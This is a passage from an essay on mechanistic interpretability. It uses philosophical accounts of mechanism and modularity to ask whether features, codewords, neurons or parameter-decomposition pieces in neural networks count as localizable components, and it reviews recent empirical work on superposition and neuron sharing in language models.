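The same thing must happen in the trained network, but it does less harm there because the codewords are longer. A feature in the small network is silenced if it loses one of its two neurons. In the trained network, a feature has five or six neurons, so losing one should lower its output by only about a fifth or a sixth. These losses should be common, because each feature shares a neuron with roughly half of the others and was active 2 per cent of the time in training, with either sign equally likely. By a rough calculation, when a feature is positive, there is about a 40 per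 cent chance that at least one negative feature shares a neuron with it.

### Whether a codeword is a component

The test of localizable activity is whether an operation belongs to a definite component. No single neuron in the trained network passes, because every neuron serves at least ten features. A feature's codeword is a better candidate, because it is a definite set of neurons and removing all of them should eliminate that feature's output, weaken the outputs of features that share a neuron with it, and leave the rest almost unchanged.

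Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation* (2011), gives reasons not to count such a thing as a part. One of his examples is ALCOVE, a model of how people categorize objects by comparing them with remembered examples. Each remembered example has its own node in the model, but in the brain the memories may be spread over large areas of cortex that also do many other things. Weiskopf accepts that ALCOVE can explain how people categorize, but denies that it describes a mechanism. If parts can be "smeared-out processes", he argues, it becomes hard to say where a mechanism ends or what distinguishes it from another. He adds in a footnote that if many capacities reuse the same network, the same parts could belong to many interlocking mechanisms. He takes this as another reason to let localization decide what counts as a part.

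Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver defend the opposite view. According to a handbook chapter by Povich, they hold that an entity in a mechanism can be any set of structural properties that researchers can detect robustly, whether or not it has a neat location. Povich (2015) answers Weiskopf more directly in *Mechanisms and Model-Based Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, arguing that distributed parts are hard to find for practical reasons and that better brain imaging can make this easier. Povich also treats the possibility that one part belongs to two mechanisms as a practical difficulty. Povich adds that allowing such parts would not turn every physical system into a mechanism, because an aggregate, whose parts have no organization, would still not be one.

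The trained network supports Piccinini and Craver on whether such parts can be found. Fifty neurons can form more than two million sets of five, yet anyone can read the 100 codewords off the incoming weights, because the large weights are clearly separated from the small ones. The decoder's weights pick out essentially the same sets. The swap test also confirms them, but it uses the decoder to get its answer, so it isn't independent evidence about the decoder.

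A codeword is less obviously a unit. In *Modeling and the autonomy of psychology* (2014), Weiskopf follows Simon in drawing a subsystem's boundaries by how strongly its elements interact, even if they are far apart. The neurons in a codeword don't interact, because the network has one hidden layer and no connections within it. They share only an input and an output. Each does roughly the same thing to the feature, and the decoder adds up the results, so a codeword looks like one of Povich's aggregates.

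The codeword's lack of internal organization means only that it is not itself a small mechanism. It can still be a component, just as a muscle is part of an arm even though it consists largely of fibres that pull in the same direction and add their forces.

When only one feature is active, any neuron in its codeword computes its ReLU. The other neurons are there mainly because each neuron is shared by ten or more features, and the decoder couldn't identify the active one from a single neuron. The feature's identity therefore has a definite location in the codeword as a whole, while each neuron separately performs the operation on the sum of all its features.

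The swap test is evidence only about identity, because the researchers move activations after the ReLUs have produced them. The network with four neurons passes the test for all 30 ordered pairs of features, since placing the values 1 and 1 on any codeword makes the output for that feature 1 and all the others 0. But it gives the wrong answer when A is 1 and B is −1. A network can therefore get a perfect score on the swap test even if its features share all their operations.

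Whether a codeword performs its feature's operation alone depends on the input. If no active feature of the opposite sign shares any of its neurons, the codeword does what a set of dedicated neurons would do for its feature, apart from leakage that a good readout can limit. By the rough calculation above, this happens about 60 per cent of the time when a feature is positive. On other inputs, some of its neurons compute a result that depends jointly on two or more features and cannot be divided into a share for each, so the operation is integrated, but only in the neurons where the codewords overlap.

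Weiskopf's later paper *Integrative modeling and the role of neural constraints* argues that psychological and neural models may describe different causal structures that are equally real. The 100-codeword and 50-neuron descriptions could be related in the same way, which would let us accept both. But they make different predictions when features of opposite sign meet, and the description in terms of separate codewords is less accurate in those cases.

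To measure how much accuracy the network loses when active features share a neuron, an experimenter could hold one feature at 1, set a second feature that shares one of its neurons to −1, and record how far the first feature's output falls. The experimenter could then repeat the test with a second feature that shares no neurons with the first. If the analysis above is right, the output should fall by about a fifth or a sixth in the first case and hardly at all in the second. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim activated only one feature at a time, so their published response curves can't show this.

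## Attempts to split the computation instead of the activations

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could read the codewords directly from the weights because their network has only 50 neurons. A language model has far too many weights for that, and a list of its features leaves out how the model computes with them. In the Sacramento experiment, ablation showed that the model's answer depended on latents for Kobe Bryant, California and capitals, but it didn't show which neurons combined them into "Sacramento".

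Even a complete list of the features that enter and leave a layer may not determine what the layer computes. Suppose the output feature is on only when the input features A and B are both on. The layer might compute ReLU(A + B − 1), or it might compute A − ReLU(A − B), which is the smaller of the two values. The formulas agree whenever A and B are each 0 or 1, but when both are ½, the first gives 0 and the second gives ½.

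To describe the operations themselves, some researchers replace parts of the model with simpler units, and others divide the model's own weights into pieces.

### Circuits of features and their error nodes

Marks and others (2025), whose work Shi and colleagues describe, inserted sparse autoencoders into a small language model, Pythia-70M, and treated each latent as a node in a graph. They estimated how much each latent affected the model's performance on a task, such as making a verb agree with its subject, and kept the latents with the largest effects, forming a graph that researchers call a *circuit*. About 100 latents accounted for most of that performance, whereas roughly 1,500 neurons accounted for only half.

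An autoencoder never rebuilds the activations h exactly, so h = ĥ + e, where ĥ is the reconstruction and e is what the latents miss. Marks and others kept e in the graph as an *error node*. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, the model stopped working properly. The circuit therefore depends on a remainder that nobody has interpreted. The circuits that the researchers did interpret were even smaller and had a faithfulness of 0.21, meaning they recovered about a fifth of the performance lost by ablating everything.

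This result shows that the latents in those dictionaries are not all the parts the model uses. The remainder may still consist of features, though. A better dictionary might capture more of it, and small errors at many layers may add up to a large disturbance.

The connections between latents are also hard to interpret. A latent's effect on a later one passes through neurons that respond to many features at once, so it changes from one input to the next. A transcoder, which predicts a layer's output from its input, avoids this by replacing the neurons with sparse units of its own:

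TC(x) = D ReLU(Ux + b) + c.

Let zᵢ be the activity of latent i, dᵢ the direction it writes, and uⱼ the direction that latent j in a later transcoder reads. If latent j is active, latent i's direct contribution to its input is

zᵢ(dᵢ · uⱼ).

Only zᵢ depends on the text. If dᵢ · uⱼ is 0.3 and latent i has a value of 2, the contribution is 0.6 whichever other latents are active. This makes the graph much easier to read, but the separation is a property of the transcoder, and the model's own neurons may still process the same features jointly. Published results on transcoders' accuracy are also mixed. Their inventors found them at least as good as autoencoders on three models, while Google DeepMind found them worse on six layers of Gemma 2 2B.

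Anthropic's circuit tracing (Ameisen and others, 2025) uses cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read the activations at one layer and help rebuild the output of that layer and every later one. The researchers build a separate replacement model for each prompt. They freeze the attention patterns, which determine how information moves between tokens, and add an error node for every token and layer. The replacement then reproduces the original model exactly on that prompt.

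The error nodes guarantee that exact match, so it is not evidence that the latents are right. A transcoder that always output zero would match just as well, because the error nodes would supply the whole output. The relevant evidence is how much of the result flows through the latents and whether interventions on them have the predicted effects in the original model.

A replacement can also match the outputs exactly but compute them differently. Shi and colleagues cite an example from another Anthropic report, in which a transcoder for addition works as a lookup table, with a separate latent for each sum. The original layer might use a table too, or it might have a general procedure for adding. A transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it replaces, so it has room for a table even if the layer doesn't. The report proposes replacing individual latents with a small number of linear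 maps, but describes this as preliminary.

### Dividing the weights

One could read the connections between features from the model's own weights instead of using replacements, but superposition distorts the readings. Suppose a layer's weights connect feature 1 to some output with strength 1 and have no intended connection from feature 2. If the two features' directions have an inner product of 0.2, measuring the weights along feature 2's direction shows a connection of 0.2. Olah and others (2025) found that for one feature in a one-layer language model, the apparent interference was as large as some of the intended connections, so no cut-off could separate the two. They label their report low-confidence.

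*Parameter decomposition* instead looks for the pieces that make up the weights. If θ is the list of all the network's weights, the method writes

θ = θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_C.

There are infinitely many ways to do this. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which Braun and others introduced in the paper with the network of 50 neurons and 100 functions, trains the components to meet these requirements:

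- **Faithfulness:** the components add up to the original weights.
- **Minimality:** on any one input, a few components are enough to reproduce the output. APD chooses them by estimating how much each contributes.
- **Simplicity:** each component has low rank, which means roughly that it reads and writes along few directions.

APD recovered the known mechanisms of several toy models, including some with features in superposition and one with representations spread across layers. But it required a lot of compute and was sensitive to its settings.

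Stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD) is cheaper. It divides each weight matrix into pieces of the form uvᵀ, each of which reads the activations along v and writes the result along u. A second network estimates how important each piece is on the current input, as a number g between 0 and 1. SPD then multiplies the piece by

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. An essential piece (g = 1) always stays at full strength, while an unimportant one (g = 0) may end up at any strength. Training rewards low values of g as long as the output stays the same.

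The random strengths rule out decompositions that give the right output only when all the supposedly unimportant pieces are removed together. For example, suppose a single weight of 1 does the same job in three contexts. A decomposition could split it into 1, 1, 1 and −2, and assign one of the 1s to each context. Removing all the other pieces would give the right output every time, but leaving a second 1 on would double it.

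When a mechanism spans several directions or layers, its pieces still have to be grouped. "Stochastic Parameter Decomposition" used toy models whose groups were already known, and left a method for finding the groups to later work.

### Whether anyone has tried this on computation in superposition

No published work seems to test parameter decomposition on a network known to compute in superposition. The closest test, by Braun and others, used a 50-neuron network that probably doesn't. The network trained on the fourth power of the error would be a better test. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has checked whether these methods separate interference from intended connections in a case where the interference is known.

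*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) discusses such networks only in theory. In a construction by Gibson, 64 small circuits run on layers 21 neurons wide, and only one circuit is active at a time. Groups of eight circuits share their starting or target neurons, so a single piece could serve all eight. The minimality requirement does not favour splitting that piece, because the network needs one piece on each input either way. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a penalty that favours pieces needed on fewer inputs.

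In the small network with four neurons and six features, a successful decomposition might still leave something unexplained. The network's incoming weights divide into six pieces, one per feature. When only feature A is on, the other five pieces receive zero, so removing any combination of them, wholly or partly, changes nothing. The decomposition therefore meets every requirement on such inputs.

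When feature A is 1 and feature B is −1, A's output disappears, and removing B's piece of the weights restores it. The pieces separate the weights that carry each feature into the neurons, but each neuron applies its ReLU to a sum of features, so dividing the weights doesn't divide the ReLU operation.

### A language model in 10,000 pieces

Bushnaq and colleagues extended SPD to a whole language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They decomposed 24 weight matrices, which are all of the model's matrices except those that convert between tokens and activations. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search over the strengths of the unimportant pieces to find the combination that would damage the output most.

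The decomposition could use up to 38,912 pieces and used about 10,000. On average, the model needed 205 of these per token. The table shows how well the model predicts text with different sets of pieces running. The last column gives the share of its training that the original model had completed when it predicted text equally well.

| Pieces running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
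| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important pieces, with random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |

Parameter decomposition also leaves a remainder. The pieces add up to nearly the whole model, but the 205 that are supposed to explain a given prediction perform only as well as the model did early in training. That is still a respectable result for replacing all four layers. Bushnaq and colleagues mention that replacing one layer of GPT-4 with an autoencoder of 16 million latents gave the performance of a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's compute, although the models differ too much for a direct comparison.

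The decomposition does less well when the search looks for damaging strengths for the supposedly unimportant pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones, where 0 means no change. The figure was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40 after 320 steps, so some combinations of these pieces strongly affect the predictions.

But in a network that computes in superposition, even a correct decomposition could fail this test. Suppose 10,000 inactive circuits each add noise of +0.001 or −0.001 to an output, with random signs. Together they typically add about 0.1, which is small compared with a signal of 1. If the search removes all the circuits with negative noise, the rest add about 5 and overwhelm the signal. However, this would require choosing different circuits to remove for each input, and in this evaluation the search had to use the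 same strengths for all 128 passages of text. A real defect in the decomposition is therefore the more likely explanation for at least part of the failure.

When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of pieces available to VPD from half to four times the original number, VPD used between about 6,500 and 7,000 of them, by a slightly different count. Transcoders with 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all of them. This suggests that VPD doesn't keep splitting pieces just because more are available, although a stable count isn't evidence that each run finds the same pieces. VPD also balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders trained in the usual way, but this advantage disappeared when both methods trained on the same objectives.

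*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026), which proposes a later method, reports that the sparsity penalty in VPD's training is often too weak or too strong, so components are active on too many inputs or too few.

Some pieces have a clear function. In the model's second layer, several attention heads attend to the previous word. Bushnaq and colleagues traced this behaviour to one pair of pieces that spans the heads. Of the pieces they ablated on one side of the pair, this pair's piece was the only one whose removal greatly reduced attention to recent words. The operation is localizable although it is spread across several heads, so treating each head as a part would have divided it.

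Other explanations looked simpler than they were. After the text "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.55. A graph of 14 pieces reproduces this prediction when the other pieces are fully off, but it fails completely when the search can turn some of them back on. A graph chosen to withstand the search had 162 pieces, even for the easier case of predicting ">" right after "u".

### Changing one operation at a time

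James Woodward, whose theory of causation underlies Craver's test, calls his condition for separate mechanisms *modularity*. A description is modular if someone could change any one of the operations it lists without changing the rules for the others, even if the results change. For example, poisoning enolase slows fermentation, but the other enzymes respond to their own raw materials in the same way.

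The condition is trivial for single weights, because an engineer can set any weight to zero without altering the rest. It is informative for operations that an explanation names, such as completing an emoticon. Bushnaq and colleagues use "modular" in a weaker sense, for networks whose distinct parts do different things on different inputs. They assume that typical networks are modular in this sense, and a method built on that assumption will return pieces whether or not the assumption is true.

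The closest thing to a test of Woodward's condition is an edit made by hand. Six pieces in the third layer respond to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", and hardly at all to the same character elsewhere. The edit changed the direction in which one of these pieces writes, to make the model follow the colon with "o" and produce a surprised face. This raised the probability of "o" as intended, but also changed predictions on other text.

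The researchers compared their manual edit with LoRA, a standard method that trains a small change to the weights from examples. LoRA trained on 947 examples changed the emoticons with fewer side effects than the manual edit. With ten examples, it did better than the manual edit on text near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers chose this task because it seemed to involve few pieces, so other behaviours may be harder to edit.

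The side effects suggest that the edited piece wasn't exactly the emoticon operation or, as Bushnaq and colleagues think possible, that its new direction disturbed the last layer. They don't show that the model's operations are inseparable, because LoRA produced a more selective change in the same weight matrix. But LoRA's success doesn't prove that the operations are modular, since LoRA may have added a new operation that overrides the old one.

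In the bracket example, ablating two pieces together lowered the probability of ">" from 0.55 to 0.05, and the model shifted toward other closing symbols, such as ")". The two pieces therefore seem to help select the right kind of bracket, while something else determines that a bracket should close. A full test of modularity would also measure how removing them affects unrelated predictions.

Pieces with separate weights can still interact by using the same neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues estimated how much each pair interacts by multiplying the overlap in the neurons their weights reach by how often both pieces are strongly active at once. In the first layer, most values were small, and the large ones came mainly from pieces in the same group and from a few pieces that interact with almost all the others. The second layer had many more interactions, which may mean that its decomposition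 is poor.

Because the index is an average, it can be low even when one operation depends completely on another for rare inputs. In the four-neuron network, A and B share one of their two neurons, so the weight overlap is ½. If B is on for 1 per cent of the inputs on which A is on, the index is only 0.005. But A's output still vanishes on the inputs where B has the opposite sign. To apply Woodward's condition, an experimenter would have to edit one operation and then test each of the others on inputs that use both it and the edited one.

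### Are features the right units?

Some researchers doubt that every mechanism decomposes into features. A chess-playing model may represent the board, but it has to choose a move from that representation. If it did so by looking up a further representation of how knights move, it would need some way of applying that representation too, and so on. At some point it must do the right thing without representing a rule. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called such knowledge *tacit*. A program that compares thousands of continuations could likewise select one move for a reason that no single internal variable represents.

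The error nodes fit this view, but an incomplete dictionary would explain them equally well. The pieces that attend to the previous word are better evidence. The model needs one of them on 96.7 per cent of tokens and the other on 99.8 per cent, so hardly any property of the text distinguishes the tokens where they are needed. A list of what the model detects in its input would omit them, although they perform a definite operation. They still read and write along directions, so they are evidence against describing a model by its input features alone, but not against describing it in terms of directions.

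Sharkey (2025), a co-author of the VPD paper, proposes in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* to define a feature as a property of the input that activates a particular mechanism. The mechanisms are the components that parameter decomposition finds. This definition makes computations more basic than representations. Under it, the latent for "coffin" and "coffee" would be a feature only if some mechanism responded to the letters "coff".

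The proposal would define a feature partly by how the network uses it, so a property that can be read out but that the network does not use would not count. Adam Shai objected in a comment that one could do the same with activations, by defining mechanisms as circuits of latents and features as whatever activates them. Sharkey agreed that the two approaches were similar but expected parameter decomposition to resolve problems such as feature splitting and absorption, because its components must add up to the original weights.

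The stable number of pieces in VPD supports Sharkey's view of feature splitting, but nobody has shown the same for feature absorption. Any flaw in the decomposition also affects Sharkey's definition of a feature. Bushnaq and colleagues noticed that some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activations pointed along or against the direction the piece reads. Sharkey's definition would treat whatever triggers either computation as one feature. The right pieces also depend on how strongly training rewards sparsity, so "mechanism" is well defined only to the extent that this choice is.

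Claflin goes further and claims that networks encode the identity of features and their integration in two complementary spaces, compressed into the same activations. In *Feature Integration Spaces*, Claflin (2026) trained an autoencoder with 50,000 latents on a middle layer of a language model with three billion parameters. A second component then used the latents to predict what the autoencoder had missed. It had a linear part and a part built from products of pairs of latents:

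½[(Σ vᵢzᵢ)² − Σ (vᵢzᵢ)²] = Σ vᵢvⱼzᵢzⱼ, summed over pairs with i < j.

Each vᵢ is a list of numbers learned for latent i, and the squares and products apply entry by entry. If integration has its own code, the products should matter a great deal.

Claflin's second component reduced the reconstruction error by 23 per cent, but about 95 per cent of its correction came from the linear part, so interactions between features contributed little. Adding one linear function of the latents to another just gives a different linear decoder, so the linear part can't show that features are combined in a special way. Claflin accepts that much larger autoencoders might learn some of it.

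Training everything together reduced the error by 41 per cent, with a similar imbalance. When the reconstruction replaced the model's activations, the linear part alone reduced the error in the model's predictions by 50.9 per cent and the products alone by 8.6 per cent. Using both reduced it by 51.9 per cent, only one percentage point more than the linear part alone.

Claflin also looked for an effect on behaviour. Another autoencoder, trained on the product part, had a latent that responded differently to formal and informal text and to emotional and neutral text. Setting this latent to various values changed the model's preference for four groups of words, and the effects of formality and emotion did not simply add up (p = 0.027). The same intervention on the linear part showed no such interaction. This is some evidence that the product part captures a real combination of features. But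 Claflin picked the latent out of 7,500 for its sensitivity to these texts and compared it with very few others, and a p-value this low occurs by chance in about one in 37 tests where there is no real effect.

The jointly trained autoencoder also developed two groups of latents, one contributing more to the direct reconstruction and the other more to the added component. Claflin takes this as a sign that the network separates identity from integration. But the language model's weights stayed fixed during training. The two groups formed in the autoencoder, which Claflin had built with separate paths for the direct reconstruction and the added component.

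## How much trained language models share their neurons

A language model's operations are integrated only if its neurons compute several things jointly. In late 2026, researchers published the most direct evidence so far on whether they do. It concerns two kinds of sharing. In sharing *across inputs*, a neuron does one job on one text and an unrelated job on another. In sharing *at one moment*, it does both jobs on the same token.

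Sharing a neuron makes operations integrated on a given input only if they use it at the same time. Suppose a neuron serves twelve unrelated features, each active on 1 per cent of tokens independently of the others. When one of them is active, there is about a 10 per cent chance that another is too. The rest of the time, the neuron can serve that feature as a dedicated neuron would. Permanently altering the neuron would still affect all twelve features, though not all on the same token.

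### Counting a neuron's jobs

In 2023, researchers at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons in a language model, even by their most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that most neurons are easy to understand with better tools and newer models.

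The neurons in many recent models are *gated*. Each one takes two weighted sums of the activations x that it receives, g · x and u · x, and outputs roughly

a = ReLU(g · x) × (u · x).

The models use a smoother function than ReLU. A neuron's output can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts each sign as a separate *pole* of the neuron. Cammarata estimates from preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood.

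These numbers depend on how one counts. A neuron that does one job when its output is positive and an unrelated job when its output is negative counts as two clean poles, although it can't do both jobs at once. Cammarata also says that the figures depend on how weak activations are treated and what counts as one job. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. It also seemed to have unrelated jobs, but in many of those cases it was detecting that the next word was "boat". The auditing tool missed this because it looked only at the preceding text.

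According to Cammarata, most of the remaining mixtures arise because a neuron comes to detect more things by association during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Superposition would instead group unrelated things that rarely occur together.

A neuron is easier to label when the features that share it are related, but those features are also more likely to be active at the same time, because related things tend to appear in the same text. The *Titanic*, voyages and steam engines, for example, are more likely to activate a neuron together than three unrelated topics. Whether this makes the operation integrated depends on what the later layers do. The neuron has one operation if those layers treat all three as one broad topic, but it processes several features jointly if they have to distinguish the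 topics.

Cammarata also re-examined the evidence that first persuaded many researchers that neurons are in superposition. In an image classifier called InceptionV1, a car feature had appeared to spread into neurons for dogs, supposedly so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads the car feature from that combination of neurons, although it is possible to do so.

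Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original InceptionV1 were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent of them were. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the smaller ones responded to broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than to combinations of unrelated things. This is evidence that a shortage of neurons does not always lead to superposition. It is consistent with the result from the small network that ignored half its features when trained with squared error, although that network could also learn to share its neurons when trained with a different loss. Results from an image classifier may also be a poor guide to language models.

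### What a neuron adds to the model's output

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at the neuron's output, because the texts that activate a neuron don't show what it contributes. An active neuron adds one fixed vector, multiplied by its activation, to the residual stream, which later layers take as input. Shone and Dunlap therefore describe a neuron as a "context-gated steering vector" in a companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*.

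They interpreted these vectors with a tool called the Jacobian lens. It estimates how small changes at one layer affect what the model represents later, averages these effects over many positions in text, and lists words that a vector promotes. They checked their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving the neurons' outputs to other layers. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

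One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It performs the same operation in both cases, like the yeast enzyme that serves several pathways, but someone who looked only at what activates it would probably call it polysemantic.

This result counts against the idea that language models work like the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions. Each neuron in that network serves many unrelated features, so it would add several concepts almost every time it was active. The result is weaker evidence against the idea that language models work like the layer that computes ANDs. Each neuron in that layer contributes slightly to thousands of gates, so it might not promote any concept strongly enough for the lens to show it. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that noise from some text positions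 corrupts the lens's average, and they propose an improved version.

A neuron that adds only one concept can still be integrated in how it combines its inputs. Suppose two features each contribute 1 to both of the sums that a gated neuron multiplies. If either is active alone, the neuron outputs 1 × 1 = 1. If both are active, it outputs 2 × 2 = 4, whereas two separate neurons with the same weights, each receiving one feature, would output a total of 2. The extra 2 depends on both features, so it can't be divided into a share for each. An ordinary ReLU neuron would just add these two features, because they have the same sign. Counting the concepts in the neuron's output can't detect this interaction, because the neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector.

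Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, but that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons while each neuron's contribution remains intelligible. This finding is also relevant to the dispute over Network A, whose weights seemed to contain nothing interpretable at any level between single numbers and the whole network.

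### How many neurons a prediction needs

Goodfire's technical paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measures how many neurons matter for each token. It studies Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which a router sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 per cent.

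That rise may matter more than it seems to, because a small percentage increase in loss can represent a lot of computation. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed, a loss 4.8 per cent above the original was equivalent to losing almost three quarters of the model's training, though the two models are too different to compare directly.

Sparse activity also doesn't show that neurons are unshared. In the network with 50 neurons and 100 functions, a single positive feature activates only 10 to 14 per cent of the neurons, even though every neuron in the network is shared.

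Tigges and colleagues also traced which earlier components activate a neuron and which later ones use its output, then grouped these pathways into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others, but some were polysemantic. Written descriptions of the neurons distinguished passages that activated them from random text with 95 per cent accuracy, though this is a fairly easy test. In a harder test, the researchers ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values simulated from its description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

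In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis for circuits as the latents of sparse autoencoders, which supports using neurons as units. Marks and others had needed far fewer latents than neurons to account for a small model's performance on a task, and this supposed advantage of latents was one reason to think that neurons were the wrong place to look for parts.

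The strongest reply to Goodfire so far is *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), by a group that posts as inneratom-ai. It applied the same limit of a 2.9 per cent rise in loss to 23 open models. The share of neurons that a model needed fell with size, from 37.9 per cent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. In three other model families, that number rose by factors of 1.4 to 6.1.

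This makes a complete account of a prediction harder to write, but it isn't evidence that each neuron does more jobs, since a larger model may perform more operations. A second result more strongly challenges the claim that neurons are clean. In two mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked unusually selective only on the tokens the router sent them. When the researchers sorted the tokens with a standard clustering method instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of their apparent cleanness came from the sorting. The group has not yet repeated this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. It also plans to test Cammarata's figure of 90 per cent.

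The choice of test prompts could matter too. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), another reply to Goodfire, notes that one purpose of interpretability is to predict how models will behave in unexpected situations. Ordinary text may rarely activate two jobs of the same neuron at once, while unusual prompts might do so often, which an average over ordinary text would not show.

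### Error correction in language models

Computation in superposition needs some way to remove interference while keeping the features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested whether language models have one. They gradually turned the residual stream activations at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, keeping their length constant, and measured how far the activations near the end of the model moved. The response starts on a plateau, where small changes have little effect. They kept turning the activations until the response passed a threshold.

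If a model protects its features, a push along a feature direction should leave the plateau sooner than an equally large push along a mixture of two features. Let t₁ and t₂ be the sizes of push needed along each direction alone, and let s₁ and s₂ be the two components of a mixed push that just reaches the threshold. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

(s₁/t₁)^p + (s₂/t₂)^p = 1.

At p = 2, if the two directions are equally sensitive, only the total length of the push matters. At larger p, a push that mixes the directions has to be longer than a push along one of them to start the response. In the limit of large p, the response starts only when one component reaches its own threshold.

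These are the results for Gemma-2-9B:

| Directions | Mean p | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between matched sentences, such as "He ran home" and "She ran home" | 2.42 | 2.29–2.62 |
| The most active latents of a sparse autoencoder | 2.28 | 2.14–2.47 |
| Directions chosen for their large effect on later layers | 2.21 | 2.01–2.42 |
| Difference between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00–2.10 |
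| Directions along which activations vary most | 2.03 | 1.94–2.12 |
| Random directions | 2.03 | 2.00–2.07 |

The fourth row is the best control, because it differs from the first only in that the paired texts share no concept. When the researchers rotated the directions in the first row towards random ones, p fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2. The results for matched sentences also held in five other models and when the researchers varied the layers and the measure of response.

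The effect is real but small, with a median p of 2.3 for the matched sentences. According to the formula, a push along an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions then has to be about 5 per cent larger than a push along either one, compared with 41 per cent if the thresholds were fully independent. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim suspect that the true effect is larger because their directions only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was 3 to 3.4 for the true directions but 2.3 to 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them.

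They argue that p must exceed 2 if a model is to single out more directions than it has dimensions. At p = 2, the response depends on

w₁(f₁ · v)² + w₂(f₂ · v)² + …,

where v is the push, the f's are the feature directions and the w's are their sensitivities. However many features there are, one can rewrite this sum using no more perpendicular directions than the space has dimensions. A p above 2 removes this obstacle, but doesn't show that the model singles out that many directions. The comparison of matched sentences used 33 directions in a space of several thousand dimensions.

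The test also doesn't show that neurons are shared. If the experimenter looks for the first sign of a response, two dedicated neurons that each stay silent until their own feature passes a threshold would give the largest possible p. The experiment changes the residual stream and measures the combined effect of nearly all the later layers, so it can't show whether dedicated or shared neurons protect the features.

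Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also consider that the plateaus may reflect a general robustness that the model learned, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the region that ordinary text produces. They report that a high p is not enough to identify a feature, because in preliminary searches the directions with the highest p often didn't otherwise behave like features.

### Superposition between the neurons

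The evidence from neurons and the evidence for superposition may both be right, because they mostly concern different places. A model could store overlapping features in its residual stream and still compute with largely unshared neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, defends this view for models that are well trained and near full capacity ("MLP" refers to the blocks of a language model that contain its neurons). Linsefors gives four reasons:

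1. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference.
2. The residual stream has a much greater need for compression.
3. Error correction that would make shared neurons workable is probably not worth its cost.
4. When Bushnaq and colleagues divided a small language model's weights into pieces, they found fewer active pieces in these blocks than there were neurons.

The second reason is plausible because every layer has to pass information through the same residual stream, whereas a neuron's activation is used within its own block. The third is less certain if the plateaus are error correction, since models would then already be doing some of it. The fourth depends on the decomposition being correct, and there were signs that part of it was wrong.

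Anthropic's interpretability team has defended a view closer to the older one. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) say that each neuron contributes to several features in ways that depend on context. They add that even with a perfect list of features, overlapping directions in the residual stream would still create useless or harmful connections. In an earlier study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team found many connections between features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Such connections would complicate a wiring diagram, but they wouldn't integrate any computation on those texts.

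### Parts whose function depends on context

If many neurons have several jobs but usually do one at a time, they would fail the standard that Burnston calls atomism. Under atomism, normal background conditions may determine whether a part can work, but not *which* function it performs. Burnston argues that critics of mechanistic explanation often assume atomism without defending it, so when a part's function varies, they conclude too quickly that the system can't be decomposed.

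The "John" neuron has one function everywhere if we describe it as adding "John", but if we describe it as helping the model recall facts, it has different functions in texts about computer security and texts about the Bible. Burnston's contextualism allows the second description, provided that the neuron has a distinct function within each context.

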